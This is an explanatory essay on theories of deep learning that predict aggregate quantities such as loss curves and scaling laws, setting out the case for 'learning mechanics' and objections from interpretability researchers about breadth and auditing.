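# Theories that predict aggregate training quantities such as loss curves: the case for them and the objections

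## What is predicted, and what counts as a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set from examples during training. Large networks have hundreds of billions of parameters. Some researchers who want a theory of training try to predict a few coarse statistics rather than the individual parameters. The main one is the loss, which measures how badly the network does at its task. Critics reply that such a theory is too coarse to be useful, or that its predictions fail outside the experiments that produced them. Much of the disagreement depends on which curve a formula describes and how much of the predicted result had already been measured, and both are easy to leave unclear.

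### A training run and its loss

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, split a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. In a language model the architecture is usually a transformer, a particular arrangement of simple operations in layers. The data is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The learning rule, in its plainest form, is gradient descent:

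new parameters = old parameters − η × (slope of the loss)

At every step, the computer takes a batch of text, works out which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. The learning rate, η, sets how far they move. The learning rate, the batch size and the width of the layers are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before the run starts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) typically ran 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

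For language models, the loss is the cross-entropy. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy is the average of these losses. If the probability was one half, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), or one bit. If it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6 nats, and if it was one, the loss is zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a network that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A cross-entropy of 2 nats means that the network gave the right token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average.

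Researchers want to know a model's loss on new text. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define this expected loss as the average over the true distribution of inputs and outputs. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers estimate it on a test set kept out of training. When a training run uses each piece of text only once, the training loss and test loss are nearly the same, because every batch is new to the network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, relied on this when they used the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss.

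### Loss curves, learning curves and scaling laws

A loss curve plots loss against training steps within one run. A learning curve plots loss against the amount of training data, and each point comes from a separate, finished run (strictly, it is an average over many runs on different random samples of the same size). A scaling law is a formula for the final loss as a function of the number of parameters, the amount of data, or the computation used.

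Researchers use the names inconsistently. Viering and Loog call the loss curve a "training curve", but found that neural-network researchers often call it a "learning curve", a habit they trace to Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network. Kaplan and colleagues also use "learning curve" when they fit a formula for loss against steps.

If a run is planned for 130 billion tokens, its loss after 30 billion will be higher than the final loss of a run planned for 30 billion from the start. This is because the learning-rate schedule usually ends with a stretch of smaller and smaller steps, which lowers the loss, and the longer run has not reached that stretch yet. A scaling law fitted to losses taken partway through training would therefore underestimate how well shorter runs perform. To avoid this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size several times, with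 a schedule matched to each training length.

These curves also need not have a simple shape. Viering and Loog collected many well-behaved learning curves that follow a power law or an exponential, but also cases in which more data made the learner worse. They concluded that no single model fits all of them.

### Aggregates and details

Loss is an aggregate quantity because it is a statistic over many examples and depends on all the weights. Sharpness is also an aggregate quantity, a single number that depends on billions of parameters. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures how strongly the loss surface curves in its most curved direction. Fine-grained quantities include the value of one weight, the inputs that excite one neuron, the circuit of components that carries out an identifiable computation, and the answer to one prompt.

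Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A formula for the loss can therefore cover both networks with almost no correction. A description of individual neurons cannot carry over in the same way, because the neurons of a 6-layer network have no natural pairing with those of a 48-layer one. However, the loss is an average over the whole test text, so knowing it is not enough to predict whether a network will get a particular question right.

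### The standard form of a scaling law

Most recent work on language models starts from this formula:

L(p, d) = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are constants, with a and b called the scaling exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues made the form popular, but in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) credit it to a 2020 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

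E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor that knew the true statistics of text, because it still could not always name the next word. A/p^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, which would remain even if a network of that size were perfectly trained. B/d^b is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The last two terms together make up the reducible loss.

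From more than 400 runs, with networks of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values are used here as illustrations, because a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the confidence intervals around the fit. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99 nats. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16, for a loss of 1.94 nats.

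Exponents from different papers are not always comparable. The exponent of 0.34 applies only to the size penalty, but Kaplan and colleagues fitted formulas without the constant E, so their exponent of 0.076 applies to the whole loss. In their formula, the loss falls as p^(−0.076), so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.95. Without a constant, the predicted loss also approaches zero as p grows, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten before that point.

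The formula also has unstated conditions. Lourie and colleagues point out that it describes networks whose other hyperparameters are well tuned. Slopes also differ between experimental regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, classes such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

### The compute-optimal exponent

Developers usually know how much compute they have and must decide how to divide it between a larger network and more data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network forward and four to compute the gradients. For a network with p parameters trained on d tokens, the total compute is therefore C ≈ 6pd, so for a fixed C, a larger p means a smaller d.

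To find the best split, replace d by C/(6p). The reducible loss becomes

A/p^a + B·(6p/C)^b

The size penalty falls as p grows and the data penalty rises. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, and that condition simplifies to

a·A/p^a = b·B/d^b

So at the optimum the two penalties keep a constant ratio, whatever the budget. Putting C/(6p) back in for d and solving gives

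p ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and d ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Raise the expression for p to the power −a, or the one for d to the power −b, and the result is the same. Both penalties shrink at one rate, and so does their sum:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

The compute-optimal exponent ab/(a+b) is always smaller than either a or b, because extra compute must go toward both more parameters and more data. With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.15. With ten times the compute, the optimal network is 2.8 times as large and is trained on 3.5 times as many tokens, and about 70% of the reducible loss remains. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. A well-balanced run 0.25 nats above the floor would end about 0.18 nats above it with ten times the compute, an improvement of only about 0.07 nats.

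"Optimal" here means the lowest loss for a given training budget, not counting the cost of using the network afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter and notes that developers deliberately go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

### Three grades of prediction

People call very different achievements "predicting the loss". The one that requires the least theory is the fitted law, where researchers estimate the constants from earlier runs and then extrapolate. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used nine computing budgets, the largest 3 × 10^21 operations, and projected the best network size for Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times larger. Their analysis favoured a network a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times the data. They trained this network, named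 it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This was a real forecast and expensive to test, but the test covered only their advice on how to divide the budget between network size and data, and they did not explain why the fitted exponents have the values they do.

A derived law comes from solving a mathematical model of training. In a standard case described by Simon and colleagues, a network's parameters move only slightly during training, so a linear approximation can replace the network. Training on squared error then becomes kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Theorists can solve this model by using the spectrum, meaning the strengths of the independent directions into which the learning problem splits, to calculate the average test error for any amount of data. The calculation closely matches the test error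 of networks that stay near the linear regime. The linear approximation fails for networks that change their internal representations as they learn.

An a priori prediction, the most demanding kind, derives the curve or the exponent from the data, the architecture and the optimiser, without fitting anything to loss measurements, and is then compared with an actual network. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested one in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Earlier theory implied that the gap between a fixed-size model's error and its floor should shrink as the amount of data raised to the power −0.5. The researchers trained translation networks on growing portions of a German–English data set, matching the theory's conditions, including its measure of error, as closely as they could. Error still followed a power law, but the exponents were −0.36 and −0.30 for the two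 network sizes, and about −0.13 when they let the network grow with the data, as practitioners do.

Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet robustly predict the observed exponents a priori across realistic settings, though they cite 2026 work by Cagnetta and colleagues as a step in that direction. A single formula can also mix grades of prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical grounds for the three-part form of their law, and the same grounds suggested values near 1/2 for both exponents. They then fitted the exponents and got 0.34 and 0.28. If both were 1/2, ten times the compute would leave 56% of the reducible loss, while the fitted values imply 70%, a difference that matters to anyone planning a budget.

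### Averages against guarantees

Classical learning theory typically gives an upper bound on a model's error rather than a prediction of its value. Given a family of models and n examples, the bound is a value that the error on new data will, with high probability, stay below. It has to hold for every distribution the data might come from, so it depends on a worst-case measure of the model family's flexibility. The best-known such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

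These guarantees have been weak for large neural networks. Hestness and colleagues found that the bounds were usually loose or even vacuous, meaning that they permit any error at all. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that when their inputs change, some bounds move in the opposite direction from the error observed in practice. Such a bound can be true but still useless for predicting the next run's score.

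An average-case theory predicts the typical loss for a given kind of data instead of guaranteeing a bound. A measured loss well above or well below the prediction refutes it, whereas a low loss can't refute an upper bound. However, the theory has to assume something about the data, and it offers no protection if that assumption is wrong. The meaning of the prediction also depends on what is averaged. Viering and Loog's learning curve averages over random training sets from a single problem. Some theoretical work averages over a population of problems, and the result need not describe any one of them.

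### From statistical physics to Chinchilla

The average-case approach came from physics, where a theory of gases predicts pressure without tracking individual molecules. Around 1990, physicists and mathematicians applied the same methods to simple networks, as in a 1992 paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby. Simon and colleagues place that paper in a line of research that lets the numbers of examples and parameters grow without limit while their ratio stays constant, which makes the averages calculable. In the same years, Amari and colleagues derived power laws for the error with exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2, depending on the assumptions. Other work was more practical. Lourie and colleagues begin their history of forecasting large training runs from small ones with Cortes and colleagues, who studied in 1993 how models improve with more data.

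Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of processor time on measurements in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four fields. The exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, far from the theoretical values, and better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Hutter (2021) later showed in *Learning Curve Theory* that shallow exponents are possible in principle, using a deliberately minimal model of learning whose error can fall with any power of the amount of data. But the model does not predict which exponent a given body of text will yield.

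Kaplan and colleagues extended the work from data alone to parameters and compute, and found trends in language models spanning more than six orders of magnitude. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues presented the three-part formula and Chinchilla, and disagreed with Kaplan's group about how to divide a compute budget. Both groups fitted their laws to experimental results. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy should fall as a power law, partly because explanations for squared error are hard to extend to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

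## The case for predicting aggregates instead of details

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that study motion. In their picture, gradients push a network through the space of its possible parameter values, much as forces push an object, until the network settles near a low point of the loss surface. They argue that the theory should mainly predict coarse statistics of this motion.

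### From known equations to coarse statistics

Scientists usually have to infer a complicated system's equations of motion from observations, but in deep learning engineers write the equations themselves by choosing the architecture, objective and update rule. They can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Imbue, an AI company that funds Jamie Simon's research, published an interview with him alongside the paper. In it, he contrasted deep learning with neuroscience, where theorists can write down any model they like but can measure very little of the brain. Since nothing about the training process is hidden, Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. The data are a partial exception, because researchers can read every training example but don't know the distribution the examples come from and have not yet found a simple way to characterise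 it.

Training is too complex to follow one parameter at a time. A network of 70 billion parameters trained for 250,000 steps passes through 1.75 × 10^16 parameter values, and in general the only way to obtain them is to do the training. Many of these details are also arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a theory that predicted each neuron's position would be predicting an accident of the random starting values.

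The quantities that follow simple rules tend to be statistics over many weights or examples. Loss is the best-known case. Sharpness is another: when researchers train a typical network by gradient descent, using the whole data set at every step, its sharpness climbs and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In networks that sort images into classes, the last layer's responses to images of the same class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages for different classes end up equally far apart. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. They also warn that most aggregates do not follow a simple general law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity, so researchers also have to find out which aggregates to study.

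Aggregate predictions are also easy to refute. If a theory predicts a sharpness near 2/η, anyone with a modest computer can train a small network and check. Simon and colleagues contrast this with mechanistic interpretability, the search for identifiable features and circuits inside trained networks, which they describe as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. The advantage is greatest for small networks, because testing a scaling law at the largest scales takes a very large training run. Readers also depend on theorists to report their checks, and Roberts and Yaida (2021) left their experimental confirmations out of their book, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, on the ground that readers could easily verify any formula themselves.

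The last step in the argument is that leaving out detail can make a theory more informative. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a fixed temperature, so an engineer can see what to change to raise the pressure. A list of the position and speed of every molecule contains more detail, but the engineer would still have to work out that volume mattered. Simon and colleagues give the example of a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as large as the world and of little use.

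### How much the theory should leave out

Simon and colleagues list seven things they want from learning mechanics: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Several of these concern how much detail to keep. They use "comprehensive" to mean that a single picture should cover the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights, without describing everything about them. They use "intuitive" to mean that theorists should prefer a simple insight to a technically complex result.

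A "humble" theory should be solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe. Every branch of physics fails outside some range of conditions, and students learn those limits along with the theory. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and they accept this in order to have a simple account of the networks they care about.

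Admitting a theory's limits is only a virtue if theorists state them before the test. If they can afterwards declare any failed prediction to be outside the theory's range, no experiment can refute the theory. Newtonian mechanics meets this standard because physicists can calculate how large its error will be at a given speed. A theory of wide networks could meet it too, if theorists could estimate its error at each width.

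*A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025), an introduction for newcomers, is more modest. It rules out any simple theory that covers the architecture, data set, hyperparameters and training procedure all at once, because there are too many variables. It describes progress up to 2025 as a few advances that nobody has yet connected.

Simon and colleagues do not claim that a coarse theory can replace finer ones. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. In the interview with Imbue, Simon said that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Critics who want theories to predict something other than aggregates mostly doubt that learning mechanics will tell them enough about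 what the other two fields study.

### Why a larger network can be easier to describe

Yaida says in the lecture slides *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks* that each added parameter makes a network simpler for someone who follows averages, even though it makes the network more complex for someone who follows individual parameters.

The reason is the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent quantities settles near a fixed value. Take a layer of n neurons before training. A neuron in the next layer receives the sum

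z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the s's are the signals from the n neurons and the w's are random weights with mean zero and variance 1/n. For given signals, the variance of z is

(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/n

which is an average over n neurons. If the squared signals are roughly independent and vary by about as much as their mean, this average typically strays from its expected value by about 10% in a layer of 100 neurons and by about 1% in a layer of 10,000. The sum z is still random, but in a wide layer it follows a bell curve whose width the theorist can calculate. One number has replaced n signals and n weights. (With several inputs, the theorist also needs to know how strongly z varies together from one input to another.)

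Training complicates this because all the weights respond to the same data, so they are no longer independent. Theorists have found two ways to let the width grow to infinity and still get a manageable result, which differ in how much each neuron contributes to the output.

In the "lazy" limit, the output is a sum over n neurons, each multiplied by 1/√n. The gradient for each neuron's incoming weights also carries a factor of 1/√n, so those weights move by about 1/√n. Together the n neurons change the output by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1, which is enough to fit the data even though no single weight moves noticeably. Because the weights move so little, the network can be approximated as linear in them. This approximation turns training into kernel regression and leaves the network's internal features as they were at the start.

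In the "rich" limit, the multiplier is 1/n, and the theorist raises the learning rate in proportion to n. Each neuron's weights then move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the features change during training, as they do in useful networks. The change in the output is n × 1 × 1/n, which is again 1. A single neuron still contributes only 1/n of the output, so theorists can describe the neurons by a probability distribution without tracking which neuron is which.

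Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment, from a 2019 paper by Chizat and colleagues, in which one finite network shows both kinds of behaviour. A network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three neurons' directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved. The loss fell in both cases, so a falling loss was not enough to tell whether the network had learned new features.

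Roberts and Yaida use infinite width only as a starting point. In their version of the limit, the network learns no representations, and the result does not depend on the training algorithm. They regard this as too simple to describe real deep networks, so they add corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. With the first correction, the measure of similarity between examples changes during training, so the network learns representations and the choice of algorithm matters again. The equations get longer but remain solvable, and the neglected terms are of order 1/n².

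Depth works against this simplification because random fluctuations build up from layer to layer. Yaida distinguishes three kinds of network by their depth relative to their width. The infinite-width theory works for shallow networks, but these don't learn representations. The corrected theory can describe "effectively deep" networks, while "overly deep" ones are chaotic and untrainable. Adding parameters therefore doesn't always make a network simpler to describe, since it matters whether they add width or depth.

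### Sampling error and differences between runs

The law of large numbers also explains why researchers can measure loss precisely, but a precise measurement doesn't mean that training gives the same loss each time.

If the loss on individual test tokens has a standard deviation σ, the mean over N independent tokens has a sampling error of σ/√N. If σ is 3 nats, for example, the error is 0.003 nats for a million tokens and 0.0003 nats for a hundred million. Real errors are larger because neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, but a bigger test set still reduces them.

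Now suppose someone trains the same architecture again with different random starting weights and a different order of data. The second network will have a somewhat different true loss. If τ is the standard deviation of the true loss between runs, the variance of a single measured result is

τ² + σ²/N

More test text shrinks the second term but not the first. To reduce the first, researchers have to repeat the training. Averaging K runs divides τ² by K, but if they score every run on the same test text, the runs share much of the sampling error, and averaging does not reduce the shared part.

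Greater width doesn't necessarily remove the differences between runs either. Yaida gives the full solution for infinitely wide networks in the simplest limit, and their trained outputs still vary across random starts, following a bell curve. The theory determines the mean and spread of that curve, and each run is one draw from it. Even if a theory correctly predicts the average loss, a developer who can afford the largest run only once also needs to know τ at that size, and can't estimate it from that run.

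### Universality and minimal models

Averaging explains how one large system can have a simple description. If the physics analogy holds, the same description will also fit systems made of different parts. Physicists call this universality. Water and oil consist of different molecules, for example, but the same equations describe how they flow through a pipe.

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) uses universality to argue that a model can explain a real system without resembling it. Its main example is the lattice gas automaton, in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Real fluids contain nothing like this, but when physicists average over many of these particles, they recover the parabolic profile of a fluid flowing smoothly through a pipe, with the fastest flow in the middle.

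Batterman and Rice explain the success with a technique called the renormalization group. A physicist replaces each small block of a system with an average to get a coarser system, then repeats the process. Many different systems end up at the same "fixed point", which further averaging leaves unchanged. These systems form a universality class, and the details that distinguish them don't affect their large-scale behaviour. The systems in the class for fluids all have locally interacting parts, conserved quantities such as momentum, and certain symmetries.

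On this view, a good explanation has to show why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features at all. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objected that the account gives no reason why the model explains the fluid and not the other way round, since both are members of the same class. He also argued that belonging to a class is itself a common feature, so the account risks becoming the "common features" view that Batterman and Rice reject. And he denied that an explanation appealing to a symmetry has to explain where the symmetry comes from.

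*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice, arguing that Lange mistook what they want to explain. Their target is a pattern across many systems, so the question of whether the model explains one particular fluid does not arise. Unless someone shows that the details are irrelevant, the match between the grid and the fluid could be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it. But *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the renormalization group cannot answer the three questions by itself.

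The dispute matters for neural networks because much of the theory rests on simplified models. If Batterman and Rice are right, a theorist who uses a linear model to explain a transformer's loss curve has to show that the omitted details do not affect the curve. If Lange is right, showing that the linear model and the transformer share the features that produce the curve may be enough. Matching the curve's shape does not show either of these things, because many different mechanisms can produce a power law.

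Theorists have part of such a demonstration for networks before training. Roberts and Yaida treat how signals pass from layer to layer as a renormalization-group flow. They sort activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that neurons apply to their inputs, into universality classes. Tanh and sine fall into one class, so signals in a deep untrained network behave similarly with either. For trained networks, Simon and colleagues offer the renormalization group only as an analogy.

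### Predictable averages without a shortcut for the details

Work on cellular automata shows that a theory of averages need not fail, even if the details of training are too intricate for any shortcut to predict.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some produce very complicated patterns. Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict it much faster than running it step by step, and he suggested that such processes are common in nature.

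Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find a coarser description of each of the 256 rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, gave each block a coarse value C, and looked for a new rule that would satisfy

C(state after N steps of the old rule) = one step of the new rule applied to C(starting state)

for every possible starting state. In other words, a person who blurred the picture first and then ran the new rule would get exactly what they would have got by running the old rule and blurring the result.

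They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If each block of three cells counts as 1 when all three are 1, and as 0 otherwise, the coarse pattern follows rule 128, under which solid regions shrink from the edges at a constant rate. Changing one of the ignored details can alter the fine pattern over an ever-growing region, but the coarse pattern stays the same.

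The strongest version of the result, for Rule 110, is less impressive. This was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and they knew it because the rule can carry out any computation. They found a predictable coarse version of it, but only by tracking the pattern 01010, which the rule can never produce. The coarse value therefore drops to zero after one step and stays there. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct, but it leaves out the behavior that makes the rule interesting. They also could not tell whether their 16 failures came from limited computing power or from a more fundamental obstacle.

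Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argued that almost all such automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. They also studied rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. With blocks of two cells, the density of cars is enough to predict later densities, and the coarse picture shows traffic jams, free-flowing traffic and empty road. With larger blocks, density alone was not enough in the coarse versions they found, because blocks with equal numbers of cars sometimes needed different coarse values.

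The current loss, like density in the larger blocks, is not enough to predict its own later values. Two training runs can have equal losses now and different losses a thousand steps later, for instance because one is about to lower its learning rate. A theory that predicts the loss therefore has to track other quantities too, which might include the learning-rate schedule and the remaining error in each direction of the data's spectrum. These would still be far fewer than the parameters. A forecast of the loss also only has to be close for typical starting states, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match for every starting state.

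### Trained weights and structured data

Israeli and Goldenfeld limited their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. Gradient descent is a simple rule, but a language model is also trained on an enormous body of text, and nobody can write down a simple rule for the text.

Training also makes a network less like a gas. Swapping the speeds of two molecules does not change the pressure, but swapping two random weights may damage a trained network. Roberts and Yaida accept that training tunes the components very finely, and that a network produces useful output only with its particular tunings. Their theory describes the statistics of many networks trained in the same way, so it does not need to reproduce the tunings of any one of them.

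The structure of the data is harder to simplify. Taking the network's width to infinity removes the details of individual neurons but leaves the training text as complicated as before. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so networks must exploit some structure in the data they succeed on. A simple theory of training is possible only if a few statistics capture most of that structure.

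Natural data have some regularities that such a theory might use. Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra and similar structure at several scales. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. When sceptics say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. But they list which statistics matter as an open problem, so the analogy with physics is weakest in its treatment of data.

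Comparisons between architectures give more direct support. Researchers found that convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well at vision when the compute, data and training methods match. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, turned the same noise into nearly identical images whether they were built on transformers or on UNets, a convolutional design. If such different designs learn almost the same function, most of their differences cannot affect what they learn much.

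Several groups have also reported that networks develop similar internal representations even when the networks differ in random starting weights, width, training task or type of data. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that the representations of language models become more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve. They suggested that networks are converging on a single "Platonic" representation.

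How similar two networks look depends on how researchers compare them. They can compare all the distances between examples in one network with those in the other, or check only whether each example has the same nearest neighbours in both. Two networks could place the same pictures closest to a given cat but put very different distances between cats and lorries. They would then score well on the second test and poorly on the first. Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues as showing that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure, and leave open how widely the convergence holds.

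This uncertainty does not rule out a theory of loss, which only needs different architectures to reach similar losses, and they can do that with different representations. It is a bigger problem for the wider programme, which also aims to describe the representations. Even for loss, universality may be incomplete, because Simon and colleagues say that scaling-law exponents may depend on details of the architecture and optimiser as well as on the data.

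### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

All the arguments from infinite width assume that an infinite network is a good guide to a real one. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. They say that many theorists hold it informally and that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

The name comes from numerical computing. To calculate how heat spreads along a metal rod, a program stores the temperature at a finite number of points. Adding points brings the answer closer to that of a continuous rod, but the calculation takes longer. Under the hypothesis, a network's width and depth are like the number of points. The size penalty A/p^a in the standard scaling law would then be a discretisation error, and developers who build larger networks would be using more compute to reduce it. The practice of tuning the learning rate on a small network and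 reusing it on a large one relies on a similar idea.

If the hypothesis is right, making a network finite should typically make it worse while saving data, time, memory and compute. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that "cannot be achieved any other way".

Proponents also extend the idea to the learning rate, which makes it a useful test case. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would become a smooth flow, so training with an ordinary learning rate is a coarse version of that flow. Large steps steer the network towards flatter parts of the loss surface, which sometimes improves its performance on new data. This benefit would count against the hypothesis if it required finite steps. In 2025, however, Cohen and colleagues closely reproduced the path of several optimisers on realistic networks by using a smooth flow with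 an added penalty on curvature, so this case does not refute the hypothesis. Their result covers training that uses the whole data set at each step, and theorists have not fully extended it to the small random batches that developers use in practice.

The example also shows that the hypothesis would be hard to refute. Whenever someone finds a benefit of finite size, defenders of the hypothesis can look for an extra term that gives an infinite network the same benefit. To make the hypothesis stricter, they would have to specify in advance which extra terms are allowed.

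A theory would also have to specify which infinite network the real one approximates. Many modern networks are residual, meaning each layer adds a correction to a running signal. If theorists scale each correction by 1/depth, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer as depth goes to infinity. If they scale it by 1/√depth, the signal follows a random path. Transformers trained under the two schemes reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

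To study scaling laws, theorists also have to let the data set grow. A network with infinitely many parameters can fit a fixed data set perfectly, so they can't use that limit to learn how loss depends on model size. They return instead to the joint limit of statistical physics, in which data and parameters grow together, much as they do when developers train larger models on more text.

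## The case for a finer or different target

A theory can correctly predict a language model's loss without explaining how the model picks its next word or whether it would do something harmful in an unusual situation. Critics of learning mechanics want a theory that addresses questions like these, but they disagree about whether it should describe the algorithm inside a particular network, the structure of the data, the shape of the loss surface, or features at some scale that researchers have yet to find.

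### Lowered ambitions

In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, LawrenceC argued that Simon and colleagues had made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. On breadth, he objected that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm any particular network has learned, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. He considered this far less ambitious than even moderate versions of interpretability research. He thought that even if learning mechanics achieved everything its proponents hope for, it would fall short of the "scientific theory of deep learning" in their title.

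Interpretability researchers have recovered the algorithm that some small networks use for clock arithmetic, where sums wrap around at a fixed value, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. These networks turn each number into an angle, combine the angles, and read off the answer. Someone who knows this can predict what such a network will do with a pair of numbers that wasn't in its training data. They couldn't predict this from the training loss alone, because a network that had memorised the addition table would also have a loss near zero.

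Auditing is even harder with a theory that predicts averages. Suppose the theory predicts exactly the loss a well-behaved language model should have, and the audited model's loss differs from that model's on only one token in a million, by 5 nats. The average loss then shifts by 0.000005 nats. With the spread in loss assumed earlier, the sampling error on a hundred million tokens is sixty times as large, so the auditor couldn't detect the rare case by comparing the measured average with the prediction.

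Simon and colleagues reply with their division of labour between physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, and they place it farthest from the psychology of a model's behaviour, with interpretability connecting the two. They accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it.

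They expect learning mechanics to help interpretability. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activation space, that a circuit occupies a small part of the network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A mathematical theory could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain how circuits form during training, much as evolution explains how organs came about.

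This concedes LawrenceC's complaint about breadth. He said that learning mechanics would not recover a network's algorithm, and Simon and colleagues assign that job to another field. Their analogy does answer the stronger charge that a theory which can't recover algorithms isn't worth having, but only if the lower level helps the higher one. That isn't guaranteed, since Darwin worked out natural selection without any atomic physics.

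In Simon and colleagues' examples, most of the help so far has gone from interpretability to theory. Interpretability researchers discovered the clock arithmetic and "induction heads", components of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Theorists then built mathematical models of both. Simon and colleagues mostly describe what learning mechanics could do for interpretability in return. But their goals include rigorous foundations for AI safety work, so they can't leave auditing entirely to interpretability researchers.

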